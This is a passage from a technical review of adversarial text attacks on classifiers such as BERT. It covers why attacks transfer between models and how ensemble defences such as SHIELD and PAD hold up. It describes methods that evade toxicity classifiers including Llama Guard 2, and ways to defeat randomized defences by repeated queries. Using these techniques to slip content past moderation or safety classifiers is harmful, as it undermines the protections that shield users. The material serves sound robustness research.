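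The search method can matter as much as the choice of stand-ins. *SEP-Attack* attacks BERT without searching against it, using ALBERT, RoBERTa, an LSTM and a CNN as stand-ins. It combines their predictions using several sets of weights and keeps replacing words after the combined prediction has flipped. It then undoes the least useful replacements and favors texts that still work when some of the remaining ones are varied. An older method runs TextFooler on a plain ensemble of stand-ins. The two methods had these success rates against BERT, with up to ten tries on it per text.

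| Dataset | TextFooler on an ensemble | SEP-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 19.1% | 70.2% |
| AG News | 12.7% | 58.8% |
| Yelp reviews | 27.5% | 93.0% |
| IMDB reviews | 37.4% | 99.1% |

A defender who had tested BERT only with the older method would have badly underestimated the risk from transferred attacks. But the figures are not transfer rates for single texts. If each of ten texts had an independent 10% chance of fooling the model, at least one would succeed 65% of the time.

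In the same experiments, TextFooler succeeded on only 7.1% of IMDB reviews when it attacked BERT directly with a limit of 100 queries. Jin and colleagues had used an average of 1,134 queries per review. A transferred attack can therefore beat a direct attack that has too few queries to finish its search, and a low success rate under such a limit does not show that a model is robust.

### What a transfer rate can show

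If a valid text made for one model also fools an ensemble, the ensemble is vulnerable on that input. Accuracy on transferred texts is therefore an upper bound on the ensemble's robust accuracy, not a lower bound. An ensemble can resist half of the texts made for one of its members and still fail on almost every input when attacked directly, as Jia and Liang's ensembles did under AddAny.

Transfer is also a rough guide to how much two models have in common. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes the transfer rate and a second measure, which divides the damage from a transferred attack by the damage from a direct attack of the same size. In the linear model, this ratio is exactly ρ if damage means the fall in the margin. A defender learns more from this ratio than from the transfer rate, which also depends on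 where an attack stops and how close each model was to a mistake before the attack.

Measured transfer can drop considerably when altered texts that no longer keep their original meaning are excluded. *DecisionRobust* (2026) took 10,093 altered versions of 1,332 samples, made to fool a decision model called Jev, and tested them unchanged on five other models. It counts an attack as successful if any altered version of a sample fools the model. On 50 film-review sentences, the success rate on the other five models ranged from 65% to 78%. After a review removed texts whose meaning had changed, the range was 17% to 39%. Success on Jev fell much less, from 94% to 74%. Including texts with changed meanings had made transfer look at least twice as effective as it was.

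A low transfer rate can also be misleading if the target model already missed most of the toxic texts before the attack. In 2025, *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* tested adversarial texts made for BERT and RoBERTa toxicity classifiers on Llama Guard 2, Meta's safety classifier based on a large language model. On Jigsaw, a set of online comments, only 1.8% to 3.1% of the texts transferred. But Llama Guard had recognised only about 6.5% of the toxic comments before any attack, because its rules do not cover ordinary rudeness. On ToxiGen, which contains hate speech about demographic groups, the rate was 8% to 15% overall and 31% to 42% for toxic texts. The paper concludes that transfer depends on the dataset and not on the architecture. But it tested only one target and two closely related types of source model, which is too few to establish this, and Yuan and colleagues found clear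 effects of architecture when they varied it separately.

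## What the models share: similar functions, data patterns and inputs

Some adversarial texts fool dozens of classifiers that were trained separately. In one news story, Yuan and colleagues changed "keep" to "preserve" and "President Bush" to "Chairman Bush", and all 63 of their classifiers then chose the wrong topic. It is very unlikely that all 63 failed by chance, so the models must share something that causes the error. Proposed explanations include the nearly linear way that networks respond to inputs, the training data, and the input-output function that good models have in common. A more recent explanation is the way networks pack many concepts into a limited space.

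### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues start from a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker may change each of n inputs by at most ε. The attacker does most damage by moving every input by the full ε in whichever direction hurts. If the weights have an average size of m, the score then changes by

ε × m × n.

The limit on each change stays the same, but their total effect grows with the number of inputs. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. If ε is 0.1 and every weight has a size of 0.05, changing one pixel by ε moves the score by 0.005, while changing all of them in the harmful direction moves it by 3.9. Changes in random directions mostly cancel and would typically move it by about 0.14.

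Neural networks are nonlinear, but designers build them largely from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this near-linearity is enough to make them vulnerable to adversarial examples. Softmax regression, a linear classifier, misclassified 99.9% of MNIST images under the same one-step attack that they used on their twelve networks.

Linearity may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. If a model is roughly linear, its errors fill broad regions, and any sufficiently large change that points partly along its gradient will reach one. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same data resemble the linear classifier trained on that data. Because that classifier's weights are stable, the directions that cause errors are stable too.

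They tested this idea by making adversarial images for a deep maxout network and giving the ones that fooled it to two simpler classifiers, softmax regression and a radial basis function (RBF) network. The RBF network is far from linear because each of its units responds only to inputs close to a particular point.

| Classifier | Gave the same wrong digit as the maxout network | Made any mistake | Same wrong digit, when both were wrong |
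|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 54.6% | about 65% | 84.6% |
| RBF network | 16.0% | about 29% | 54.3% |

The middle column follows from the other two, because a classifier that gives the same wrong digit has also made a mistake. Almost two thirds of the images that fooled the deep network also fooled a linear classifier, and the two usually gave the same wrong digit.

The 84.6% match rate is less striking than it looks, because some digits resemble each other. Guessing among the nine wrong digits would match 11% of the time, but a damaged 4 may look like a 9 to almost any classifier. The RBF network works very differently from the maxout network, yet it matched it in more than half of their shared mistakes. It matched softmax regression about as often (53.6%), which Goodfellow and colleagues take as a sign that the RBF network is partly linear too, but resemblance between digits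 could also explain these figures. The 30-point gap between softmax regression and the RBF network in matching the maxout network is better evidence for the linear view, though Goodfellow and colleagues accept that this view does not explain every shared mistake.

The accumulation of many small effects is probably not the main cause of adversarial examples in text. An attacker cannot change every word imperceptibly and has to replace a few words outright. These swaps can still add up in a linear classifier, because each one changes the score by the difference between two words' weights. If 40 words in a long review have a usable synonym and each swap moves the score by 0.1, the total change is 4. But a short text offers fewer swaps, and Jin and colleagues could attack short SNLI sentences about as easily as long film reviews.

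The idea that models resemble one simple classifier carries over better to text, because it does not require small changes to the input. For example, Jia and Liang's logistic regression lost about the same share of its score under attack as an ensemble of neural networks did.

### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, locate the shared weakness in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

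average of y · f(x) > 0.

A feature is robustly useful if the average of y · f(x) stays above zero even after an attacker changes every input, within the permitted limit, to make y · f(x) as low as possible. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary inputs but not under this attack. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any feature that predicts the label, robust or not, so an accurate model tends to learn both kinds.

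To show that non-robust features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set of images whose labels look wrong to people. For each image, they chose a different class, changed the pixels slightly until a trained network assigned the image to that class, and relabelled it to match. A picture that is plainly a dog might now be labelled "cat", with only the small pixel changes connecting it to cats. They then trained new networks on these images and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

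| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strictest test. If every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns from visible shapes will call real dogs cats and do worse than chance. It can score 43.7% only by learning from the small changes, which must contain patterns that also identify real cats. With random targets, a few visible features could have correlated with the new labels, but a separate analysis that Ilyas and colleagues cite found this effect to be small.

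They also did the reverse, building a training set that kept mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on those images produced a fairly robust network. Removing patterns from the data therefore improved robustness, which changing the random seed does not do.

If two networks learn the same non-robust features, a change that reverses those features will fool both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five architectures and adversarial images made for a ResNet-50 network. The architectures that learned most from ResNet-50's relabelled images were also fooled most often by its adversarial images. Five architectures is a small sample, and a generally more capable architecture might learn better from any data, but the result is what the theory predicts.

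The theory does not cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge a counterexample by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed changes that fool one network but do not transfer to others. He found that a new network could not learn to classify from them. In the linear model described earlier, these changes would belong to the private part of a network's gradient, which averaging can shrink, while changes that exploit predictive patterns in the data would belong mostly to the shared part.

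### Rules made from word counts

In text, a pattern of this kind can be as simple as a word that appears mostly in one class. Yuan and colleagues measured such patterns with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word w and a label z occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(w, z) = log₂ [ p(w, z) / (p(w) p(z)) ].

A PMI of zero means the word is no help in predicting the label, and each additional point means the two occur together twice as often. The pairs Yuan and colleagues list include "average" and "mediocre", which are synonyms in WordNet.

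| Word | Score with "positive" | Score with "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| average | 5.741 | 5.004 |
| mediocre | 2.086 | 6.408 |

Replacing "average" with "mediocre" lowers the association with positive reviews by 3.655 and raises the association with negative ones by 1.404. The published scores appear to include a constant, which cancels out in these differences. Judging by the scores, about 60% of the uses of "average" in the training data are in positive reviews, compared with about 5% for "mediocre".

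Yuan and colleagues add the two changes together, which gives this swap a strength of 5.059. To attack a positive review, they apply the strongest available swap, then the next strongest, until they have changed 30% of the words. They never query the model under attack.

With two labels, this procedure is a direct attack on naive Bayes, a linear classifier that adds up one score for each word. The strength of a swap is the amount it moves the classifier's log-odds, and a strength of 5.059 multiplies the odds of "negative" over "positive" by about 30. Testing the resulting texts on neural networks is therefore a text version of Goodfellow and colleagues' agreement test, and shows how far the networks share the weaknesses of a classifier that learns only from word counts.

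Yuan and colleagues also derived rules from an ensemble of six networks. They made every permitted single-word swap in the training texts, recorded how far each swap moved the ensemble's scores towards a wrong label, and averaged the results for each pair of words. The table shows each method's success rate. PWWS, the greedy synonym search described earlier, attacks each model directly.

| Models attacked | News: word counts | News: ensemble rules | News: PWWS | Film reviews: word counts | Film reviews: ensemble rules | Film reviews: PWWS |
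|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 63 | 39.6% | 69.0% | 69.1% | 79.0% | 87.7% | 92.0% |
| LSTM | 45.1% | 75.9% | 64.1% | 87.3% | 95.3% | 95.2% |
| CNN | 39.7% | 75.1% | 76.1% | 84.3% | 89.1% | 93.5% |
| BERT | 19.7% | 33.0% | 33.2% | 45.1% | 58.3% | 78.5% |

Attacks based only on word counts fooled the models on 79.0% of film reviews. The ensemble's rules did almost as well as a direct search, which took about 98 queries per film review and 176 per news story. These rules beat word counts by 29 percentage points on news, compared with 9 on film reviews. Sentiment probably depends more on single words, whereas the networks seem to rely on shared patterns in classifying news that word counts don't capture.

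These figures overstate the shared weakness somewhat. The six networks used to find the ensemble's rules seem to be among the 63 attacked. The rules also keep changing words up to the 30% limit, while a search can stop as soon as the prediction flips. Replacing that many words would cause some errors however the attacker chose them. Random replacements reduced BERT's accuracy somewhat in Jin and colleagues' test, so part of the 45.1% success rate against BERT probably comes from the number of replacements alone.

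Yuan and colleagues also repeated the procedure on SNLI and tested the ensemble's rules on three models that had not been used to find them. The rules succeeded on 72.4%, 73.8% and 68.4% of examples. TextFooler, which attacked the same models directly with about 24 queries per example, succeeded on 72.9%, 75.8% and 67.7%.

The models also rely on the same words. Yuan and colleagues hid each word of the headline "Storage, servers bruise HP earnings" in turn and measured how far the correct label's score fell. Most models other than BERT and its relatives depended mainly on "Storage", "servers" and "HP".

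### Whether the swaps keep the meaning

Calling a film "mediocre" is less favourable than calling it "average". If enough swaps of this kind turn a positive review into a lukewarm one, a classifier that changes its answer may be right. The success of the rules would then show that the models have learned similar word meanings, as well as any defects they share.

WordNet makes this problem worse because it groups synonyms by sense, and many attacks ignore which sense a sentence uses. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example of a reviewer who highly recommends a film. "Commend" fits that sense of "recommend", but "urge" belongs to another. They examined 4,140 adversarial news texts that PWWS had made for BERT. Of the 26,600 replacement words, 20.2% matched the sense of the original word, while 75.4% were synonyms of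 some other sense. A program chose the senses and will have made some mistakes, but probably too few to reverse such a large majority. Yuan and colleagues also took their swaps from WordNet, so many of their rules are likely to have the same fault.

Human ratings of synonym swaps are mixed. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, raters tended to disagree that the new word preserved the meaning, for every attack tested. But an adversarial example is valid as long as its correct label stays the same, and *Double Perturbation* (2021) asked annotators about the sentiment of whole texts. A synonym swap left their answer unchanged for 85% of the original examples and 71% of the examples the attack constructed.

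The results on news are more convincing than those on film reviews, even though the success rates are lower, because a wrong synonym rarely changes the topic of a news story. If "President Bush" becomes "Chairman Bush", a reader would still recognise a story about Congress and taxes. Most of the errors that the rules cause on news are therefore probably real. For film reviews, some of the successes counted in the 79.0% and 87.7% will be cases where the substitution changed the opinion itself.

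### The same function inside different models

Two copies with different seeds can have very different weights, which might seem to offer some protection. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, prove that it need not. They consider a model that turns an input x into an internal representation φ(x), a list of H numbers, and computes its score as

f(x) = w · φ(x).

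A second model mixes up those internal numbers with an invertible matrix Q and adjusts its weights to compensate. Its representation is Q⁻¹φ(x) and its weights are Qᵀw, so its score is

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · Q Q⁻¹ φ(x) = w · φ(x).

The matrices cancel for every input, including altered ones. Any change to the input therefore affects both models equally, and an adversarial example for one also works on the other. Their gradients with respect to the input are also identical, so ρ in the earlier model is 1. Averaging a thousand such models would give the same function as one of them, even if no two shared any weights.

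An attack on the internal representation behaves differently. Adding a vector δ to it changes the first model's score by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. If Q is a random rotation, the best attack on the first model points in a random direction as far as the second is concerned. It is equally likely to raise or lower the second model's score, and the expected size of its effect, as a share of its effect on the first, is approximately

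√(2 / (πH)).

For H = 768, the width of the standard BERT model, this is about 2.9%. The chance of carrying over even a fifth of the effect is less than one in two million.

Attackers who submit text can change only the input, so internal differences between an ensemble's members do not make adversarial examples transfer less. Fine-tuned copies of BERT also share their pretraining, so their internal representations are probably much more alike than if they differed by a random rotation.

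The proof covers the extreme case in which two models compute exactly the same function. Real copies do not, as the disagreements among McCoy and colleagues' BERT models showed, and Gupta and colleagues note that real networks differ by more than a rotation. The proof shows why models with different weights can have the same weaknesses, but it does not explain why training leads separate models to similar functions.

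Gupta and colleagues tested the distinction on ten ResNet18 image classifiers that differed only in their seeds and reached about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The researchers took 20 images of one class and searched for a single change that would make a network assign all of them to another chosen class. They changed either the pixels or the numbers inside a chosen layer, and ran the search against one, three, five or seven of the networks. They then tried the resulting change on networks they had not attacked.

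Changes to the pixels worked about as well on the new networks as on the attacked ones, or slightly less well. Changes to internal layers were far less successful on new networks, although some first-layer changes partly transferred, perhaps because the networks' representations are still similar there. Searching against more networks did not noticeably improve transfer.

This is strong transfer between copies that differ only in their seeds, but the attack was also powerful. The limit on the change ranged from 0.25 to 1.0, and if pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the largest limit would have let the attacker replace the whole picture. Like the text triggers described earlier, a single change that has to work on 20 images is also less likely to depend on the quirks of one network. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well small changes made for a single image would transfer.

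### Concepts that share space

A newer explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than its internal space has dimensions. Each concept corresponds to a direction in that space. A space with 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, so when a network represents thousands of concepts, some of their directions overlap. A concept then appears slightly active whenever an overlapping one is present.

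On ordinary inputs this interference stays small because few concepts are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. Suppose a concept overlaps with 50 others by 0.1 each. Raising each of the others by 0.2 makes the first appear to rise by 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1, although nothing relevant to it has changed. The effects add up as in the linear account, but the superposition account also predicts which directions will be harmful.

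Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied this in small networks. Each input contained evidence for several classes, and the correct answer was the class with the most total evidence. The network had to compress this evidence into a layer with fewer dimensions than classes, such as two dimensions for seven classes. Because the correct answer was defined exactly, they could check that a change had fooled the network without altering that answer. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

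They then varied how the evidence for different classes occurred together, and tested transfer between networks that differed only in their seeds.

| Evidence for different classes | Transfer rate |
|---|---|
| Occurs independently | 5% |
| Occurs in fixed pairs | 33% |
| Follows a circular pattern, with neighbouring classes often occurring together | 98% |

When the evidence was independent, each network could arrange the classes differently, and an attack that worked on one arrangement failed on another. The circular pattern forced almost every network into the same arrangement, apart from a rotation that doesn't affect attacks on the input. The architecture and training method stayed the same, so the change in data alone raised the base transfer rate from almost zero to almost 100%.

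These networks are far simpler than a text classifier. Stevinson and colleagues also trained larger image classifiers with five seeds each and found that the overlaps between classes in the final layer were very similar across seeds, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99. This supports part of the explanation, but similar overlaps alone do not show how often attacks transfer. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples but not necessary.

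In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small networks that stored 100 features in 20 units, more superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. But vulnerability dipped at one level of superposition, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their superposition would predict.

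Gorton and Lewis had no way to change the amount of superposition in ResNet18, so they could test only whether adversarially trained models have less of it. They estimated superposition from how well a second network could break the model's internal activity down into separate features. This worked better for adversarially trained models, as would be expected if they have less superposition. The result fits the theory but cannot show how much superposition contributes to an ordinary network's vulnerability.

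Neither study tested text, but language models do have more to represent than they have dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues point out that one version of Llama 3 chooses among more than 128,000 word pieces using 4,096 internal dimensions. Words also occur together in strong, regular patterns, so separately trained models may well arrange them similarly, as the small networks did with the circular pattern.

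### Networks or data

The cause of a model's vulnerability can differ from the reason other models share it. In Stevinson and colleagues' small networks, squeezing many classes into a narrow layer caused the vulnerability, while the data determined whether networks trained from different random seeds had the same weakness.

For text, the rules based on word counts are the best evidence that much of the shared weakness comes from the data and the task. They were made without any neural network, yet they fooled most of the LSTMs and CNNs on film reviews. The model still matters, because the same rules worked only about half as often on BERT as on LSTMs. Tokenisation and architecture also affected transfer in Yuan and colleagues' other experiments.

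Whether shared architecture or shared data matters more may also depend on the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compared programs that recognise faked images. Transfer depended more on whether two detectors had the same underlying architecture for one attack, and more on whether they had the same pretraining and training data for another. The study's explanation, that different attacks probe different shared weaknesses, remains a conjecture because it did not measure the detectors' gradients or representations. The members of a seed ensemble share both architecture and data, so they would be exposed to either attack.

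Models trained on the same data can share fewer adversarial examples if their training goals differ. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial images for a network trained on adversarial examples, and an ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of them. Images made for one member of their seed ensemble gave the whole ensemble an error rate of 87.9%. The adversarially trained network was also larger, so the comparison is not exact, but changing the training goal seems to have reduced the shared weakness much more than changing the seeds did.

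## Ensembles built to disagree or to vary their answers

The members of a seed ensemble share weaknesses partly because nothing in their training discourages it. A defender can reward the members for responding differently to the same text, or combine them at random so that the scores keep changing while an attacker searches. Both kinds of defence have achieved much larger gains on text than plain averaging usually does, in one case raising BERT's accuracy under attack from 26% to 73%. But the attacks in these tests were not designed for those defences, and some image defences that had looked equally strong failed once researchers adapted the attack.

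### Several heads with random weights

*SHIELD* (Le, Park and Lee, 2020) starts with a trained text classifier and replaces its last layer, which turns the network's internal summary of a text into a score for each label. The replacement is five small networks, called heads, and the rest of the classifier stays frozen. Each head takes the same summary as input and produces its own scores.

For each text, a further small layer computes a weight w_j for each head j, meant to reflect how well that head handles such texts. SHIELD then adds random noise g_j and computes a second weight:

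α_j = exp((w_j + g_j)/τ) / [exp((w₁ + g₁)/τ) + … + exp((w₅ + g₅)/τ)].

The final score is the average of the heads' scores, each multiplied by α_j w_j. When the setting τ is small, one head gets nearly all of the weight w_j. Changing a word or resubmitting the same text can therefore change which head dominates.

SHIELD's switching between heads is meant to mislead the attacker's search. TextFooler and similar attacks compare the scores of many slightly different texts and treat any difference as an effect of the wording. With SHIELD, a score may fall only because the model switched to another head, and the attacker then keeps a useless substitution. Of the 14 attacks that Le and colleagues examined, 13 search by comparing scores in this way.

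The heads also have to differ from each other. An automatic search chooses one, two or three hidden layers for each head and favours combinations in which the heads' gradients with respect to the input words point in different directions.

### Comparison with a plain ensemble

Le and colleagues compared SHIELD with three ensembles of five complete models. The first simply averages the models. The second uses diversity training (DT), which discourages the members' gradients from pointing the same way. The third uses adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), which trains the members to give different scores to the labels they do not predict.

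The tests covered film reviews, hate speech and clickbait headlines. The attacks were TextFooler, PWWS and DeepWordBug, which misspells important words. The table gives the averages for a recurrent network, the type that includes LSTMs. The scores on unaltered text are F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms.

| Defence | F1 on unaltered text | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
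| None | 86 | 27% |
| Plain ensemble | 89 | 24% |
| ADP ensemble | 88 | 28% |
| DT ensemble | 88 | 36% |
| SHIELD | 87 | 54% |

The plain ensemble gained three points on unaltered text and lost three under attack, much like the reading-comprehension ensembles of Jia and Liang. But plain averaging sometimes does well against attacks. For a convolutional network on clickbait headlines, it raised accuracy under the PWWS attack from 57% to 78%, close to the 80% for DT and 81% for SHIELD.

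ADP may have done poorly because two of the three datasets have only two labels. On those datasets, only one label remains besides the one a model predicts, so ADP has little to vary.

DT directly targets ρ, the shared sensitivity in the earlier linear model. In principle, it could even make the members' gradients oppose each other and cancel when averaged. But accurate members must all respond to evidence that bears on the label, which limits how much DT can reduce ρ. DT's gain of nine points over the single network suggests that it removed some shared weaknesses but left most of them.

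SHIELD also raised the average accuracy of pretrained models under the same three attacks, from 31% to 58% for BERT and from 21% to 62% for RoBERTa. With adversarial training, the averages were 45% and 44%. Le and colleagues did not test the three five-model ensembles on BERT or RoBERTa, because training several copies at once needed more memory than their graphics processor had.

Some of SHIELD's lead may come from its tuning. The SHIELD paper chose τ for each dataset by measuring accuracy on validation data under TextFooler and DeepWordBug, two of the three attacks in the comparison. It also reported the best single model across all attacks on the test set.

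### Three sub-models with different attention

*PAD* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) builds an ensemble of three sub-models from one trained model. It freezes the trained model and adds a separate set of small layers for each sub-model to the first attention layer. In models such as BERT, attention determines how much each word draws on every other word. The sub-models share all other weights, and the ensemble's output is determined by vote.

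The method relies on the observation that most altered texts do not fool a good classifier. For about 91% of IMDB reviews, BERT gives the right answer on more than nine tenths of the permitted word substitutions. If the texts that fool one sub-model differ from those that fool another, few will fool two of the three. The old hope that averaging "washes out" adversarial examples rests on the same idea, but this method tries to create the necessary differences through training.

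At each word position l, every sub-model has a list of attention scores. PAD scales each list to length 1 and stacks the three lists as the rows of a matrix D_l. It then measures their diversity as

det(D_l D_lᵀ),

which is the squared volume of the solid that the three lists span. If every pair of lists has the same cosine c, this equals (1 − c)²(1 + 2c). The value is 1 when the sub-models attend to entirely different words, 0.5 when c is 0.5, and only 0.028 when c is 0.9. Training minimises the classification error minus 0.1 times the average determinant.

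Yang and colleagues give the example of a review that reads "I like this movie, it is really nice!" One sub-model can classify it as positive from "like" and the other two from "nice", so replacing "like" should affect only one vote.

The tests of PAD used 500 texts from each dataset and limited the attacks to changing less than a quarter of each text. The table shows robust accuracy for BERT on film reviews. ASCC is a single model trained to resist any mixture of each word's synonyms.

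| Attack | BERT | Adversarial training | ASCC | SHIELD | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER (lookalike characters) | 52.5% | 51.0% | 53.0% | 53.5% | 55.5% |
| DeepWordBug (misspellings) | 61.8% | 59.2% | 71.4% | 75.2% | 83.5% |
| TextFooler (synonyms) | 33.0% | 42.6% | 72.2% | 64.4% | 72.5% |
| BertAttack (words proposed by BERT) | 26.4% | 31.8% | 39.6% | 40.2% | 73.0% |
| SCPN (rewritten sentences) | 53.1% | 51.0% | 53.6% | 53.2% | 57.5% |

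With 500 texts, the standard error is about two points, so PAD and ASCC did equally well against TextFooler. PAD's clearest success was against BertAttack, where it led the next best defence by almost 33 points. With RoBERTa, however, PAD scored 62.0%, barely ahead of SHIELD at 60.5% and ASCC at 60.0%. But on longer IMDB reviews, PAD raised BERT's accuracy under BertAttack from 9% to 57%, while SHIELD reached only 27%.

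The diversity term's contribution to this gain is unclear, because Yang and colleagues do not report a version without it. They tried weights from 0.1 to 1 for the term and found that large values reduced robustness. Three sub-models trained in the ordinary way might have achieved part of the gain. Using five sub-models instead of three added only about two points. Moving PAD's extra layers to a later attention layer, where the scores no longer correspond directly to the original words, also made little difference to robustness.

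PAD's accuracy on unaltered text also matched the original model's to two decimal places on all three datasets, for both BERT and RoBERTa. The sub-models therefore seem to agree with the original model on almost all unaltered text, but they may still differ in useful ways on altered text.

### Fewer shared weaknesses or a confused search

An ensemble can resist an attack because few adversarial texts can fool it, or because the attack fails to find the ones that can. Only the first kind of protection would still work against a better search.

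SHIELD's results suggest that search matters a lot. SCPNA, which rewrites a sentence to fit a template, is the only one of the 14 attacks that does not search step by step.

 For RoBERTa, Le and colleagues measured these accuracies before and after adding SHIELD.

| Dataset | TextFooler, before → after | SCPNA, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5% → 39% | 27% → 28% |
| Hate speech | 12% → 37% | 23% → 30% |
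| Clickbait | 50% → 93% | 40% → 40% |

SHIELD helped far more against the attack that searches than against the one that rewrites whole sentences. This fits the idea that SHIELD works by confusing the search, but rewritten sentences may also exploit weaknesses that all the heads share. PAD, which has no random weights, also gained little against rewritten sentences, which fits the second explanation.

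Le and colleagues also tested the two parts of SHIELD separately. Averaged over the three datasets and three main attacks, RoBERTa's accuracy was 21% without a defence, 36% with random weights alone, 43% with differently built heads alone and 62% with both. Randomness therefore explains only part of the gain. However, the heads share every earlier layer, so if an altered review produces an internal summary resembling a negative review's, all five heads receive the same misleading summary. Yang and colleagues make this criticism of SHIELD. It applies less to PAD, whose sub-models differ from the first attention layer onwards.

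An attacker can reduce the effect of random weights by submitting each text several times and averaging the scores. Suppose the noise gives each score a standard deviation of 0.1, and a substitution lowers the true average score by 0.05. If the noise follows a bell curve, a single score taken after the substitution will be lower than one taken before it only 64% of the time. Averaging 25 scores for each text raises this to 96%. The attack then takes 25 times as many queries, which is still feasible if queries are not limited.

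Le and colleagues argue that repeated queries give the attacker no further information, because a small enough τ preserves the ranking of the heads. But dividing all the weights by τ never changes their order. Whether the noise changes it depends on how far apart the weights are before the noise is added. If they are far apart, the noise has little effect and the attacker faces an almost fixed system, although its scores may jump from one text to the next. If they are close, the noise can change their order, but the attacker can remove much of its effect by averaging the results of repeated queries.

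Choosing a head at random can even help an attacker who gets several attempts. In a simplified example where a text fools only one of five heads, a majority vote would block it every time. A system that picks one head at random for each query would let it through 20% of the time, so someone who posts it ten times has an 89% chance of getting it through at least once.

Voting can also hide an attacker's progress, even without randomness, because it conceals the sub-models' scores. Fair tests would let the attack read the sub-models' probabilities in PAD and average over the noise in SHIELD. The published tests of both defences use existing attacks.

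### Attacks redesigned for the defence

The best evidence on redesigned attacks comes from research on images. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues tested whether combining several weak defences could produce a strong one. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the system and built a new attack for each combination.

One of the combinations, feature squeezing, runs a classifier on the original image, a smoothed copy and a copy with fewer colours. If the three outputs differ too much, the system flags the image as adversarial. Its designers reported 99.74% detection accuracy on handwritten digits against attacks that did not account for the defence.

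He and colleagues first attacked the components, using a gradient-based search from several random starting points and keeping images that still fooled the classifier after squeezing. Reducing the digits to pure black and white raised the average size of the change needed from 1.38 to 3.86, but the attack still succeeded on every image. Smoothing with the recommended filter did not raise this average. They then defeated the combined detector by searching for images that the classifier misread in the same way with and without squeezing.

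Warren He and colleagues also broke an ensemble of specialist classifiers and a combination of three separately designed detectors. Fooling all three detectors took barely more distortion than fooling the strongest one. They suggest that this is partly because adversarial examples made for one defence also work against others, which is another case of shared weaknesses.

These results show that a high score against attacks not adapted to the defence is weak evidence of robustness, even when the defence combines parts that seem to make up for each other's weaknesses. SHIELD or PAD might still withstand adapted attacks, because a text attacker has fewer changes to choose from and may find no valid combination that works.

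A weak search for adversarial examples can make even a plain ensemble look robust. Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *Strength in Numbers*, attacked image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a gradient method and varied the number of steps. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy under attack.

| System | 5 steps | 20 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 29% | 9% | 4% |
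| Two ordinary networks, averaged | 52% | 38% | 2% |
| One adversarially trained network | 46% | 45% | 44% |
| Two adversarially trained together | 56% | 52% | 52% |

Against a 20-step attack, the ordinary pair of networks appeared four times as robust as the single network, but this advantage disappeared when the attack ran for 500 steps. The two networks differed only in their random starting weights, so averaging alone had made the adversarial images harder to find but had not removed them. Adversarially trained networks lost little accuracy as the number of steps increased, which suggests that their protection was real.

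### Training an ensemble against attacks on itself

To train the pair in the last row, Grefenstette and colleagues searched at each step for images that fooled the average of the two networks, then updated both networks to classify those images correctly. They compared this pair with two controls of the same total size: a single, wider network and a pair adversarially trained separately and averaged afterwards. The pair trained together kept 52% accuracy after 500 steps, compared with 47% for each control.

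Averaging two separately trained robust networks was no better than making one network larger. The extra five points came from training the ensemble's networks together. Four networks trained this way scored 52% after 20 steps, the same as two, so adding members did not clearly help.

Joint training also produced members that depended on each other. In the group of four, the individual networks classified between 49% and 79% of unaltered images correctly, while the ensemble classified 87.6%. Under the strongest attack, the members' accuracy was between 24% and 44%, and the ensemble's was 49.7%. In a seed ensemble, by contrast, each member alone is almost as accurate as the whole group. Grefenstette and colleagues suggest that each member may be more confident on the images where it is robust, and so have more influence on the average for those images, but they did not test this.

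Accuracy on unaltered inputs was lower for the jointly trained pair (87%) than for the ordinary pair (95%), although a single adversarially trained network did worse, at 84%.

### Different word vectors

*Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers* proposes a simpler way to vary an ensemble's members, by changing the number of dimensions in their word vectors. The researchers trained ten LSTM classifiers with word vectors of between 100 and 1,100 dimensions, attacked each one with a method based on TextFooler, and tested the resulting texts on the other classifiers and on ensembles of three or five.

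On IMDB reviews, the classifiers averaged 27% accuracy on adversarial texts made to fool them, while the ensembles of five averaged 77% across the same ten sets of texts. But a single classifier also averaged 77% on texts made to fool a classifier of a different size, so combining five classifiers was no better than switching to one of a different size. None of the texts came from a direct attack on an ensemble.

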